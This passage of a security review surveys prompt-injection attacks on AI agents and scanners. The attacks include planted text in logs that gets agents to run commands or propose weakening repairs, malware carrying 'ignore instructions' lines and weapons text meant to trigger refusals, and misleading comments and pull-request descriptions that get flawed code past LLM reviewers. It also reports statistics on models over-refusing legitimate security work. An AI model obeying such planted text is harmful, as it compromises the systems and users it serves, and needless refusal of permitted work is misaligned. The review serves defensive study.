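In LogJack, the instruction not to carry out fixes worked well for seven of the eight models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of copying the planted command fell from 53.8% to 1.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 52.5% to zero. No model ran a risky command on a benign control. Llama 3.3 70B still copied the planted command in 30.0% of attack trials (95% confidence interval 23.0–37.7). It followed the instruction in all 50 control trials, so the planted text must have overridden that instruction when the model copied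 the command.

An operator who gives this instruction loses the automatic repairs, but the agent still has its tools, and whether it uses them depends on the model. In June 2026 the company Tenet Security showed that a fake error report could get coding agents to run an attacker's program. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, the agents did so even when told to ignore such content. Removing the tools or the access limits the agent more reliably. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) found that one of three open models acted on a customer's planted note in 156 of 165 attempts to triage failed software tests, while the other two did so 12 and 9 times. The restrictions around the agent blocked all of these actions.

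An agent that only reports can still pass on to a person a repair suggested by an attacker. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes attacks designed with this in mind. Text planted in error logs and records of web requests gave a false cause for the fault and a matching repair that would weaken the system, such as going back to an older version of a program with known security holes. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed or carried out that repair.

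The attacks succeeded in 90% of 180 trials on average, with a rate of 96% against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Ten stock injection phrases, tested on GPT-4o in place of the false diagnosis, all failed, and the agent identified more than half of them as malicious. A false diagnosis fits the agent's existing task of explaining the fault and fixing it.

The agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one trial, GPT-4o looked up the web server's exact version, which the attacker had not known, and added it to the explanation. An engineer who checked that detail would find it correct and might then trust the repair. Pasquini and colleagues did not measure how often engineers would approve such a repair.

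### Agents that investigate a compromised computer

After a break-in, some investigators now use an agent to collect and read evidence from the affected computers. The attacker already controls these computers and can leave text in their settings for the agent to read. Nakajima's Black Hat Asia 2026 talk, *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, describes tests of agents connected to Velociraptor, a tool that gathers evidence from an organisation's machines. The planted text imitated the end of the tool's data and included a request, supposedly from an administrator, for a clean verdict.

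Nakajima tried four ways of asking the agent to check the computer's scheduled tasks (programs set to start at certain times). The requests became more casual from the first to the last. The first gave the agent steps to follow, told it what to look for and required an answer in a fixed form. The last asked for a quick look and a sentence or so in reply. With 50 trials for each combination, the attacker succeeded in hiding the evidence at these rates:

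| Request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual request | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

With the same planted text, Qwen3-235B went from never hiding the evidence to always hiding it when the investigator reworded the request. A single success rate for a model can therefore be badly misleading. An organisation might test its agent with a careful prompt and find no problem, but the agent could still hide evidence when an analyst types a more casual one.

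Nakajima credits the fixed form, which leaves the model little room to change its output or be diverted. This is plausible and fits Pandey and Bhujang's finding that imitated structure corrupted far more summaries than labels. But the first request also told the agent to look for signs such as odd file locations, and the experiment didn't vary the form and the instructions separately, so the clear instructions may have helped more than the form did.

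In demonstrations, agents also used Velociraptor to run the attacker's program, reach a second computer and send data out. Nakajima gave no success rates for these actions. Velociraptor's more limited investigator role blocks them, but it doesn't prevent evidence from being hidden or harmless programs from being reported as malicious.

Nakajima also recommends that a person check whether each answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands and stays within the expected scope. These checks could catch a hijacked tool, but a false report that the computer is clean would pass all three. The reviewer would therefore also need to look at some of the evidence.

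### The OpenClaw flaw

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can connect to a user's email, cloud accounts and computer. It also reads its own logs when the user asks for help with a fault. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the company's researchers were fixing their own installation when they saw browser names from outside visitors in the logs the agent had just read.

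When a connection closed early, OpenClaw logged the request headers containing the browser name and the address of the page that had opened the connection, without altering either. A sender could fit nearly 15,000 characters into the two headers combined without logging in. Eye Security counted more than 10,000 copies of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, though that doesn't mean anyone attacked them.

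The researchers could not reliably get the agent to follow their planted text. In the test they show, the agent read the text, warned of a possible injection and took no action. They did not say which model the agent ran on, and OpenClaw users can choose different models, so other installations may respond differently.

The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, before Eye Security published its report. Eye Security had suggested removing or cleaning the headers, limiting their length, and keeping raw logs that contain outsiders' text away from agents. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) rates the severity as low, 3.1 out of 10, and files the flaw under CWE-117, the MITRE entry that covers log forging. The low rating makes sense because the flaw has no effect until a user asks for help and a model treats the logged text as trustworthy.

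Other agents were easier to mislead. In August 2026 Tenet Security demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the logs of the internet company Cloudflare, whose firewall blocks malicious web requests. The firewall blocked the attacker's request but recorded it word for word. When somebody asked the agent to review the blocked requests, it mistook the planted text for a genuine finding and redirected the targeted company's web address to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten on the set-up Cloudflare recommended, but does not name the model Claude Code was running.

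## Malicious software that carries messages for AI scanners

Researchers wrote most of the planted text in the tests above, but real attackers have tried this too. Since June 2025, security companies that collect and analyze malicious software have found several programs containing text meant for an AI model that might scan them. The text shows that somebody tried to influence a scanner, but none of the reports on these cases identifies a scanner in real use that cleared malware because of it.

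### Two early attempts

In early June 2025, somebody in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a malicious program to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many security programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes the program, which its author had apparently named Skynet. It contained instructions for a model to ignore its existing ones, take on an unrelated job and reply with a phrase meaning it had found no malware. A scanner that only searched the model's reply for such a phrase might have cleared the program.

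Check Point Research tried the text on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. It failed on both, and they carried on analysing the code. Skynet was probably a prototype, since it displayed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone. Check Point Research could only guess why the author had added the text.

The second case was a working package on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Koi Security reported in December 2025 on the package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, whose name imitated a popular tool for checking code. When a programmer installed it, it sent the attacker the computer's environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys. Version 1.2.1 also contained a line of text with an instruction to forget everything and a claim that the code was legitimate and had been tested internally. No part of the program used this line, so it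 was presumably there for a model to read.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had been downloaded 18,988 times and was still available. The package's history offers a simpler explanation for this than the text having worked. An automated project that analyses packages had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but according to Koi Security, npm did not remove it, vulnerability databases listed only the old version, and the attacker kept publishing new ones. Koi Security does not know whether the text ever fooled a security tool. The text did help to expose the package, because it triggered an alert in Koi Security's own scanner, which looks for attempts to manipulate AI.

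Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* covers scripts found in March 2026 that carried reassuring comments, but by June some attackers seemed to have a different aim.

### The Hades campaign

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that steals programmers' passwords and access keys. Many versions are worms, which use the stolen keys to publish infected releases of other packages. The first wave came in September 2025, according to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*. Zscaler links the earlier waves to a group called TeamPCP, which put the worm's source code online on 12 May 2026. Anyone could have used the code after that, so it is less clear who was behind the early June wave, which security companies call Hades.

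Hades spread through PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Some infected packages were real tools for biology and medical research, while others had names that differed by a letter or two from those of popular packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* counted 60 infected releases of 37 packages.

The main malicious file opened with a long comment, which is text in the code that the computer skips when running the program. The comment contained fake instructions for a model and text on forbidden topics. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that it included requests for help making biological and nuclear weapons. The scrambled malicious code followed the comment.

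Security companies disagree about what the text was for. Socket thinks the attacker wanted the model to refuse before it reached the malicious code. OSV's *MAL-2026-5324* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, similarly states that the text causes scanners to skip the file, but it cites no test. StepSecurity describes the text as an order to ignore the code and report the package as clean. The companies may have looked at different versions of the file, or the text may have served both purposes. A scanner might resist the order and still fail to return a verdict, so defenders need to prepare for both false clean reports and missing verdicts.

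None of these companies reported that the text had caused a scanner in real use to let a package through. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* describes six packages that the attackers uploaded in under a minute on 8 June. They used a JavaScript program to upload Python packages, which was an immediate warning sign, and Endor Labs quarantined all six within 30 minutes. Socket published its AI scanner's correct analysis of another package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the file with the weapons text, so the result doesn't show whether the scanner could have handled that text.

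### How a refusal becomes a gap in scanning

AI companies train models to refuse to help with weapons, and many add a separate safety filter that can block the model's input or output. A refusal is usually the safe result in a conversation, but in a scanner it can let malware through. Suppose the library's web developers scan every package before they install it. The scanner sends each file to a model and asks for a list of anything suspicious. If the model refuses, the list is empty. A scanner that checks only whether the list has entries will report no findings and pass the package, even though the model never finished analysing it.

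Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, tested the first half of this process for the security company JFrog. The test file, from a related npm package, opened with text made to look like classified weapons documents. He gave it to models in chatbots, through the programming interface (API), in the coding agent Claude Code, and on a local machine. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in every case. Gemini's filter blocked it through the API but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified the planted text and the scrambled code.

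Cohen does not give the models' versions, and he expects the results to change as companies adjust their filters. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* mentions an informal test in which Anthropic's Fable paused the chat after a user gave it the Hades file. One user's experience is weak evidence, but it fits Cohen's results for Claude.

The planted text did not fool the models in the blocked cases. Cohen saw parts of some answers before the filter removed them, and they already mentioned the scrambled code and the planted text. A more capable model behind the same filter would probably have done no better. His tests show that planted text can stop an analysis, but whether the malware then gets past the scanner depends on what the scanner's software does next.

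A scanner is exposed if it sends the model raw files with their comments, uses a model or filter that refuses certain topics, and counts a missing answer as a pass. It is most exposed if the model checks every package first and the other checks run only on packages the model flags.

The text's position in the file matters for some designs. An agent that reads a file piece by piece may stop at text placed at the top and never reach the code. If a scanner sends the whole file at once, Cohen says, the filter would react to the text wherever it appears.

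Cohen advises developers to mark the file clearly as data. This may help the model ignore instructions in the file, but it might not help against a filter that reacts to the text's subject regardless of who wrote it.

### Checks that the text does not affect

Socket points out that several conventional checks still work on Hades. Signature rules search a file for patterns known from earlier malware, and adding a comment at the top doesn't change the patterns further down. Code parsers break a program into its working parts and normally discard the comments, so the planted text doesn't reach the rules that examine those parts. Other programs measure how random a stretch of text looks, which helps them find scrambled code.

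A behavioural test runs the package on an isolated computer and records what it does. The computer skips the comment, so the test still records the malware downloading the extra software it needs and searching for passwords. None of these checks has to interpret English, so text about weapons can't trigger a refusal.

Checks that don't use a model have weaknesses too. Some Hades packages launched the malware from compiled code, so a check of the Python source alone would have missed it. According to OSV, the packages could also detect whether they were running on an isolated test machine. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* describes a broader shift towards malware that stays inactive on such machines. Models are useful partly because they can often tell that scrambled code is suspicious without running it, and a team that stopped using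 them would lose that ability.

### How much refusals matter

Socket considers the weapons text a practical trick against simple systems that rely on a model to sort packages first, but not a "magical bypass". Schneier (2026) quotes this assessment in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* without adding evidence of his own. Cohen sounds more worried, arguing that a company that makes its model more cautious also gives attackers a more reliable way to switch it off.

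The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Cohen also recommends conventional checks and says they were enough to catch the package he studied. The risk depends mostly on how many organisations approve a package when the model reports nothing, and neither Socket nor Cohen gives that number.

Some researchers complain more broadly that models refuse too much legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 real requests from a US student competition in defending computer systems. The models, which the abstract does not name, refused 34.3% of malware-analysis tasks and 43.8% of tasks to make a system harder to attack. They refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning.

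A scanner's standard prompt may get fewer refusals than a student's request, so 34.3% is not an estimate for scanners. The figure still suggests that developers should plan for refusals even when no attacker is trying to cause them.

More lenient rules for security work would help defenders, but they probably wouldn't stop the Hades trick. The text it used was about biological and nuclear weapons, and AI companies have good reasons to filter those subjects strictly. The companies are also under pressure not to loosen their safeguards. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* reports that the US government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, partly because of a claim that users could get around the models' guardrails.

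Ideally, a filter would distinguish a request for help with a weapon from a file that contains such a request. But if a filter let everything in a file through, somebody who wanted help with a weapon could put the request in a file and ask the model to analyze it.

### Later packages

By 17 June 2026, Socket had reported an npm package that contained instructions for the model, comments meant to trigger safety refusals, and enough extra text to crowd the malicious code out of the prompt.

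In July, AWS predicted that more malicious packages would carry hidden instructions for AI scanners, but it did not describe a case of its own. Zscaler thinks other attackers already have the technique, and says the release of the worm's source code in May made it reusable. By Zscaler's timeline, though, the text for scanners first appeared in June, so the May release probably didn't include it. Still, anyone who has an infected package can copy the text from it.

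### What a scanner should record

Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result, neither a pass nor a finding. Zscaler likewise says a scanner should escalate a file it refuses to analyse and never clear it. A scanner therefore needs a "not analysed" result alongside "malicious" and "no finding". It should record "no finding" only if the model received the whole file and returned a complete answer in the expected form. It should record "not analysed" if the answer is blocked, empty or cut off, or if the software can't read it.

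The scanner should also record which file and model were involved and what went wrong, so that staff can spot a sudden rise in refusals. If it received part of an answer before the filter blocked the rest, it should save that part too, since the partial answers in Cohen's tests already described the malware.

The package should then wait until another check has finished. Cohen suggests static analysis, an isolated test run or review by a person. His mixed results suggest that a second model might also be able to read the file, but an attacker could include text that stops both models. Zscaler recommends a waiting period before anyone installs a new release, which would leave time for these checks.

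A legitimate biology package might mention a dangerous virus and trigger the same filter, so a refusal does not prove that a package is malicious. Text written to manipulate a scanner is much stronger evidence, and Cohen recommends treating it as a warning sign regardless of the model's verdict.

Escalating every refusal to a person could let an attacker keep the reviewers busy by publishing hundreds of harmless packages that trigger refusals. It would be better to run the automated checks first and send people only the packages those checks can't settle.

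## Whether reassuring comments make a model miss malicious or vulnerable code

The planted text in the Hades packages kept some models from finishing their analysis. An attacker who adds a reassuring comment instead wants the model to finish and wrongly report that the code is safe.

Studies from 2026 disagree about whether reassuring comments make models miss malicious or vulnerable code. In *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, Thornton (2026) found no significant effect on any of eight models. Cloudflare (2026) reported that models caught 67.3% of malicious scripts without added comments, but only 53.3% when comments made up less than 1% of the file. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got four detectors to change their verdicts on more than 90% of the flaws the detectors had previously caught. Cloudflare used malicious code, whose author means harm, while the other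 two studies used vulnerable code, which contains a mistake an attacker could exploit.

### Fixed comments on short programs

Thornton wrote 100 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, mostly 15 to 60 lines long, each with one known flaw. Each program had up to eight versions that ran identically and differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and others had accurate, neutral or misleading ones. The version that Thornton calls adversarial cited past security reviews, made-up ticket numbers or protections elsewhere in the system. Three other versions had more elaborate comments, such as detailed records of a fake security sign-off, but Thornton made these for only 30 of the programs. The study ran 9,366 trials using several prompts.

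Some flaws are much harder to find than others, so Thornton used a paired design, comparing each model's answers on the same program with and without the adversarial comments. Programs on which the answer stays the same provide no evidence of an effect. The rest are either losses, where the model caught the flaw only without the comments, or gains, where it caught the flaw only with them. If the comments have no effect, losses and gains should be about equally common.

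| Model | Caught without comments | Caught with adversarial comments | Losses | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
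| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

The eight models had 48 losses and 53 gains in total, so these comments had no large effect on average. The test could still have missed a smaller effect on a single model. Five losses and no gains would give a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance, and Thornton considers a drop of five percentage points large enough to matter in practice.

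The scoring could also have hidden some missed flaws. A program searched each answer for words that name the flaw, so a model that repeated a comment's denial of the flaw could get credit for finding it. Thornton checked 14 answers about code with the elaborate comments and found one such case. He argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same word list applies to both versions, but this error can't cancel out because the version without comments has no denial to repeat.

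### Why some comments seemed to help

GPT-5.2 caught all 30 flaws in the programs with elaborate comments containing fake sign-off records, but it also caught all 30 when those programs had no comments. The comments therefore did not improve detection in these programs. They appear to help only if the 100% result is compared with GPT-5.2's 93% detection rate without comments, which covers the full set of 100 flaws.

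Thornton had used the first 30 programs on his list, which happened to be easier. None was in Java, where the models missed the most flaws. Without comments, the commercial models caught 98.0% of the flaws in these 30 programs and 90.5% in the other 70. Comparing results on the same 30 programs removes nearly all of the apparent benefit.

The same accident weakens the evidence that elaborate comments are harmless. Thornton tried them only on flaws that the models almost always caught, which are probably the hardest to hide. The ordinary adversarial comments did mislead three commercial models about one of the harder programs, a Java program with a flaw in a multi-step permission check.

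### Real scripts with notices for AI reviewers

Cloudflare runs small programs called Workers for its customers. In March 2026, its threat researchers were investigating a surge of Workers that acted as proxies, which relay other people's internet traffic. One contained thousands of lines of notices to AI reviewers, which described the code as part of a legitimate private project and repeated in several languages that it was harmless. The researchers flagged this Worker during routine analysis, and they do not report that the notices had fooled a scanner.

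The researchers first tested such notices on snippets of roughly 1,500 words. For most of the cheaper models, the notices made detection more likely. They then ran a larger experiment with 100 complete scripts that Cloudflare had confirmed as malicious or abusive, including 52 for phishing (stealing passwords with fake web pages) and 35 for proxies. Software inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments at random points in each script.

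The experiment took 18,400 calls to seven models. Cloudflare describes three as frontier models, the most capable kind, and four as cheaper and faster, but does not name them. The number of calls would fit eight models better than seven, and Cloudflare does not explain the discrepancy.

| Share of the file taken up by comments | Evaluations | Scripts detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 789 | 67.3% |
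| Under 1% | 2,528 | 53.3% |
| 1–10% | 822 | 77.0% |
| 25–50% | 283 | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 439 | 98.9% |

Cloudflare calls the range below 1% the "bypass zone" and concludes that a few comments can lead a model to the wrong verdict, while a great many reveal the attack. This is plausible, but the rows contain different mixtures of scripts, which may explain some of the difference between them.

### How file size distorts the comparison

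Suppose that each comment is 500 characters long. A single comment takes up about 2% of a 25 KB script, so that script can never appear in the row for shares under 1%. A 5 MB script stays in that row until it has about 100 comments. The row therefore contains a disproportionate number of evaluations of large files, which the models had trouble with even when there were no comments:

| Size of script | Scripts | Detected with no comments | With 1 comment | With 20 comments |
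|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 65.2% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 69.6% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 13.6% | 12.3% |

This table allows a fairer comparison because the same 100 scripts appear in every column. On average, 20 comments made practically no difference to detection. Weighting each row by its number of scripts gives average detection of 66.8% with no comments, 65.1% with one and 66.9% with 20.

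File size alone could produce the 53.3%. Scripts over 3 MB are 33% of the collection. If they made up about 51% of the evaluations in the row for shares under 1%, that row would average 53.3% even if the comments had no effect on any script. Cloudflare does not publish the actual proportion, but 51% is plausible, since the comments' share stays below 1% in large scripts at most comment counts and quickly rises above it in small ones.

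The same problem affects the high detection rates for files that are more than half comments. These files probably started out small, and the models already caught about 96% of scripts under 500 KB that had no comments. A rise from about 96% to 98.9% is much less impressive than a rise from 67.3%.

Comments may still have had a small effect in the largest files, where detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%. With only 33 scripts, that drop could easily be chance. Trimming could also explain it. The models' input limits ranged from 376 KB to 2.8 MB of text, so Cloudflare cut scripts over 3 MB to fit, which may sometimes have removed the malicious part. Large scripts may also differ from small ones in what they do, which the published tables do not show.

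Other evidence also points to file size as a serious weakness. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 512 large files from npm packages, 166 of them malicious. The scanners used GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna or DeepSeek V4 Flash and missed between 28% and 40% of the malicious files. In five of the six set-ups, they could not analyse about 30% of the 512 files, and the study counted those files as judged clean. The miss rate fell to between 16% and 22% when software simplified the code and, if a file was still too large, sent the model only the most suspicious parts.

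Attackers can exploit this weakness without writing a persuasive comment, by putting a few malicious lines in a file with several megabytes of ordinary library code. Many honest developers also include that much library code when they bundle a program for the web. Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis, but that would leave most of the file in place.

### The model that missed more scripts

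An average can hide a model that comments do mislead. Cloudflare's results for the individual models varied widely:

| Model | No comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Cheaper 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Cheaper 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Cheaper 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Cheaper 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |

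With 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. The model read the same scripts both times, so differences in file size can't explain the drop. But almost all of the extra misses must have been in larger files, because detection of scripts under 500 KB stayed at 99% or more across all the models with 20 comments.

The 90% figure is odd because the model must have flagged at least 23 of the 33 scripts over 3 MB to reach it, while the average for all models was about six. Yet it could read only 376 KB of each script, less than any other model. It may have labelled many fragments malicious just because they looked strange, and the comments may then have made it less likely to do so. Cloudflare tested no harmless scripts, so we can't tell from its results whether the model was good at spotting malicious code or just tended to call code malicious.

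A related experiment supports the second possibility. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the same code with different information about its author, the purpose of the review or an earlier verdict. This information raised or lowered the flagging rates for vulnerable and harmless code together, by nearly the same amount, so the models became no better at telling the two apart.

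At 1,000 comments, two of the frontier models failed in a different way, sometimes returning garbled text or refusals instead of a verdict. Cloudflare doesn't say how often this happened, and it left malformed answers out of its table of comment shares. A build pipeline that blocks code only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let these scripts through, much like the package scanners that treat a refusal as a pass.

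The language of the comments mattered too. With 1,000 comments, one cheaper model flagged 68% of scripts when the comments were in English and 82% when they were in Russian.

### Comments tailored to the detector

Unlike Thornton and Cloudflare, Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker learn from failed attempts. They studied null-pointer dereferences, in which a program uses an object that may not exist and usually crashes if it doesn't. For example, the library's catalogue might look up a member's record and read the name from it without checking that the lookup found anybody.

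A coding agent running Qwen3.6-27B wrote new functions with this kind of flaw, based on past flaws in real open-source projects. The code had to build and pass any tests the project had, and a second model had to confirm that the flaw was real, which left 125 functions. The attacker then read the detector's explanation of why a function was unsafe and wrote a comment to contradict an assumption in it.

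The comment usually claimed that something outside the visible code prevented the problem. In the library's case, it might say that the login page has already confirmed that the member exists. A detector given only the lookup function cannot check this.

The attacker wrote comments in ten styles, including a short note, a security analysis and made-up results from testing tools. If all ten failed, it revised each one for up to five more rounds. The attack counted as a success if any of the comments, up to 60 in all, worked. For comparison, Wu and Nita-Rotaru also tried one fixed comment that said only that the object existed.

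| Detector and the model it runs on | Fixed comment | Ten tailored comments | After revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3-4B) | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o mini) | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o) | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The percentages count only flaws that the detector had caught without the comments. An attack on another type of flaw, in which a program uses memory it has already released, succeeded 73% to 100% of the time.

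VulTrial's design made the attacker's job easier. One copy of GPT-4o looks for flaws in the code and another defends it. The defending copy used the false comment as an argument, and the copies acting as a review board accepted that argument.

The style of the comment also mattered. Over all rounds, a fake security analysis worked 81% of the time and fake test results 46%. One detector's output included a sensible reason to doubt the test results: tests may not cover every situation.

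Part of the success probably came from the number of attempts. The detectors did not always give the same verdict on the same code. For example, VulTrial caught 105 of the 125 flaws in one run without comments and 98 in another. If a detector had a 5% chance of missing a flaw on each attempt, it would have about a 95% chance of missing that flaw at least once in 60 attempts. Wu and Nita-Rotaru did not run the detectors 60 times on the unchanged code to measure this.

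However, luck can't explain the whole effect. On the first attempt, the tailored comments worked 15% to 37% of the time, depending on the style, compared with about 9% for the fixed comment. Successes due to luck also help an attacker, because the flawed code still passes review.

Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming variables, can also flip a model's verdict, as Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) found in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*.

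### What reconciles the results

The biggest difference between the studies is whether the attacker can try again. Thornton's three open models changed their answers on 22 to 29 of the 100 programs when the comments changed, but losses and gains roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved. An attacker who can test several comments in advance can submit a version that the model misses. Thornton's balanced results are therefore compatible with the high success rates in *ALIBI*.

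How much this helps an attacker depends on what they can see. Wu and Nita-Rotaru assumed that the attacker had a private copy of the detector and could read its explanations. With that access, about 30 queries were enough to get roughly 90% of the flaws past it. An attacker with only one attempt against an unfamiliar reviewer is much closer to the situation Thornton tested.

The type of claim also matters, though probably in combination with the type of flaw. Thornton's adversarial comments also cited protections outside the visible code, and they still failed on average. The model can recognise many of his flaws, such as SQL injection, from a few lines. But whether a missing object can crash a program often depends on code elsewhere, so a claim about that code can decide the model's answer. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, flaws that required reasoning about what the code does were 1.3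 to 2 times as susceptible to misleading context as flaws with an obvious pattern.

A fixed false claim can also lower detection if it seems to come from a trusted source. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models real functions of up to 150 lines with notes from a static analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that the code contained a safety check. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false notes lowered detection by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7 Max. Three other new models showed no significant drop. All seven ran with reasoning turned off.

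Comments falsely claiming that a check was missing did not significantly lower accuracy for any model. Liu and Gao think that a warning makes a model look for the check, whereas a reassurance lets it move on without looking. DeepSeek Chat disputed 80% of the false warnings but only 28% of the false reassurances. When they asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false reassurances, so it could usually recognise them but often hadn't tried to verify them.

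Code length explains much of the disagreement between Thornton's results and Cloudflare's. Thornton's programs fit easily into a model's input, so the model always received the flawed code. In Cloudflare's largest scripts, the models often missed the malicious code whether or not there were comments.

How much model strength matters is less clear. Thornton's weaker models missed far more flaws than the stronger ones, but the comments did not make the weaker models worse on average. Their answers did change more often, which would help an attacker who can retry. The four detectors in *ALIBI* ran on small or old models, so their rates of over 90% may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. The closest evidence on those models is Canale's test with security alerts, in which an adaptive attacker's cover stories sometimes worked on Gemini 4.

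## Pull request descriptions that misrepresent a change

Unlike a code comment, which usually concerns the few lines next to it, a pull request description covers the whole change and often gives the reason for it. A false description can therefore affect how a review agent reads every line.

### Why reviewers need the author's account

The code in a pull request shows what will change, but often not why. Suppose someone proposes deleting three lines of code that limit how often a visitor to the library's login page can guess a password. The lines may be redundant because the library has moved the limit to another part of the site, or deleting them may leave every member's account open to password guessing. The deleted lines look the same either way, so a reviewer turns to the description to learn what the author intended.

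*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) analysed 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects and surveyed developers, 60% of whom called descriptions very or extremely important. Developers use them to understand a change, find the relevant code and keep a record of past decisions. When a description explained the code, the odds that the project merged the change were 12–20% higher. This is only a correlation, and careful programmers may write both better code and better descriptions. Models can also use descriptions. *LAURA* (2025), which drafts review comments, gives its model the description and the commit message (a short note saved with the change) along with the code.

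*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the author of a pull request controls its documentation and tests as well as its description, and treats all of this material as claims that a reviewer must verify against the code. An attacker can lie in any of it, even in a test, by building a false assumption into it.

### One flaw, fifteen descriptions

Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026), in *SEVRA-BENCH*, measured how often review agents reject a change that brings back a known flaw. They collected 150 real fixes for publicly disclosed flaws and turned each one into a pull request that removed the fix. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote titles and descriptions for each change in 15 styles, which made 2,250 pull requests:

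| Kind of claim | What the description claimed |
|---|---|
| Mostly checkable against the change itself | It is routine build or test maintenance; it tidies the code without changing what it does; it is minor and has passed the automated checks; tests cover it |
| Depends on the rest of the project | The deleted check is redundant; the change fixes a bug; the change improves security |
| Depends on something outside the project | Expert guidance calls for it; a security analysis found it safe; another program needs it for compatibility; the team has already approved it |
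| Pressure or distraction | Customers are suffering until it goes in; an AI agent wrote it; dense jargon; a long list of unrelated harmless edits |

Each agent could read the changed files, search the rest of the project and look at earlier pull requests before approving or rejecting the change. Its instructions were to review the code, with no mention of security. Melo and colleagues tested eight models this way, with one review per pull request.

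### How the researchers chose the hard cases

The published results cover only 1,062 of the 2,250 pull requests. Melo and colleagues first ran two cheap models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano, on the full set and dropped the 1,188 pull requests that both models rejected.

The rejection rates therefore apply only to difficult cases. A strong model would probably have rejected nearly all the dropped cases. If it rejected 70% of the 1,062 difficult cases and all 1,188 dropped ones, its rejection rate on the full set would be about 86%.

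Every pull request in the hard set had already fooled Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-nano or both. These two were also among the eight models tested, so their scores look worse than they should. If both repeated their earlier verdicts, their rejection rates could not add up to more than 100%. The other weak models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and Grok Code Fast, were not used to select the pull requests, so their results are better evidence.

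The selection also distorted the comparison between description styles. All 15 styles accompany the same 150 changes in the full set, but not in the hard set, because descriptions claiming earlier approval often got past the two cheap models and those claiming a simple tidy-up rarely did. The remaining tidy-up cases probably contain the flaws that are hardest to see, which would make tidy-up descriptions look more effective than they are. The true gap between the styles may therefore be larger than the published one.

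### What the agents could and could not check

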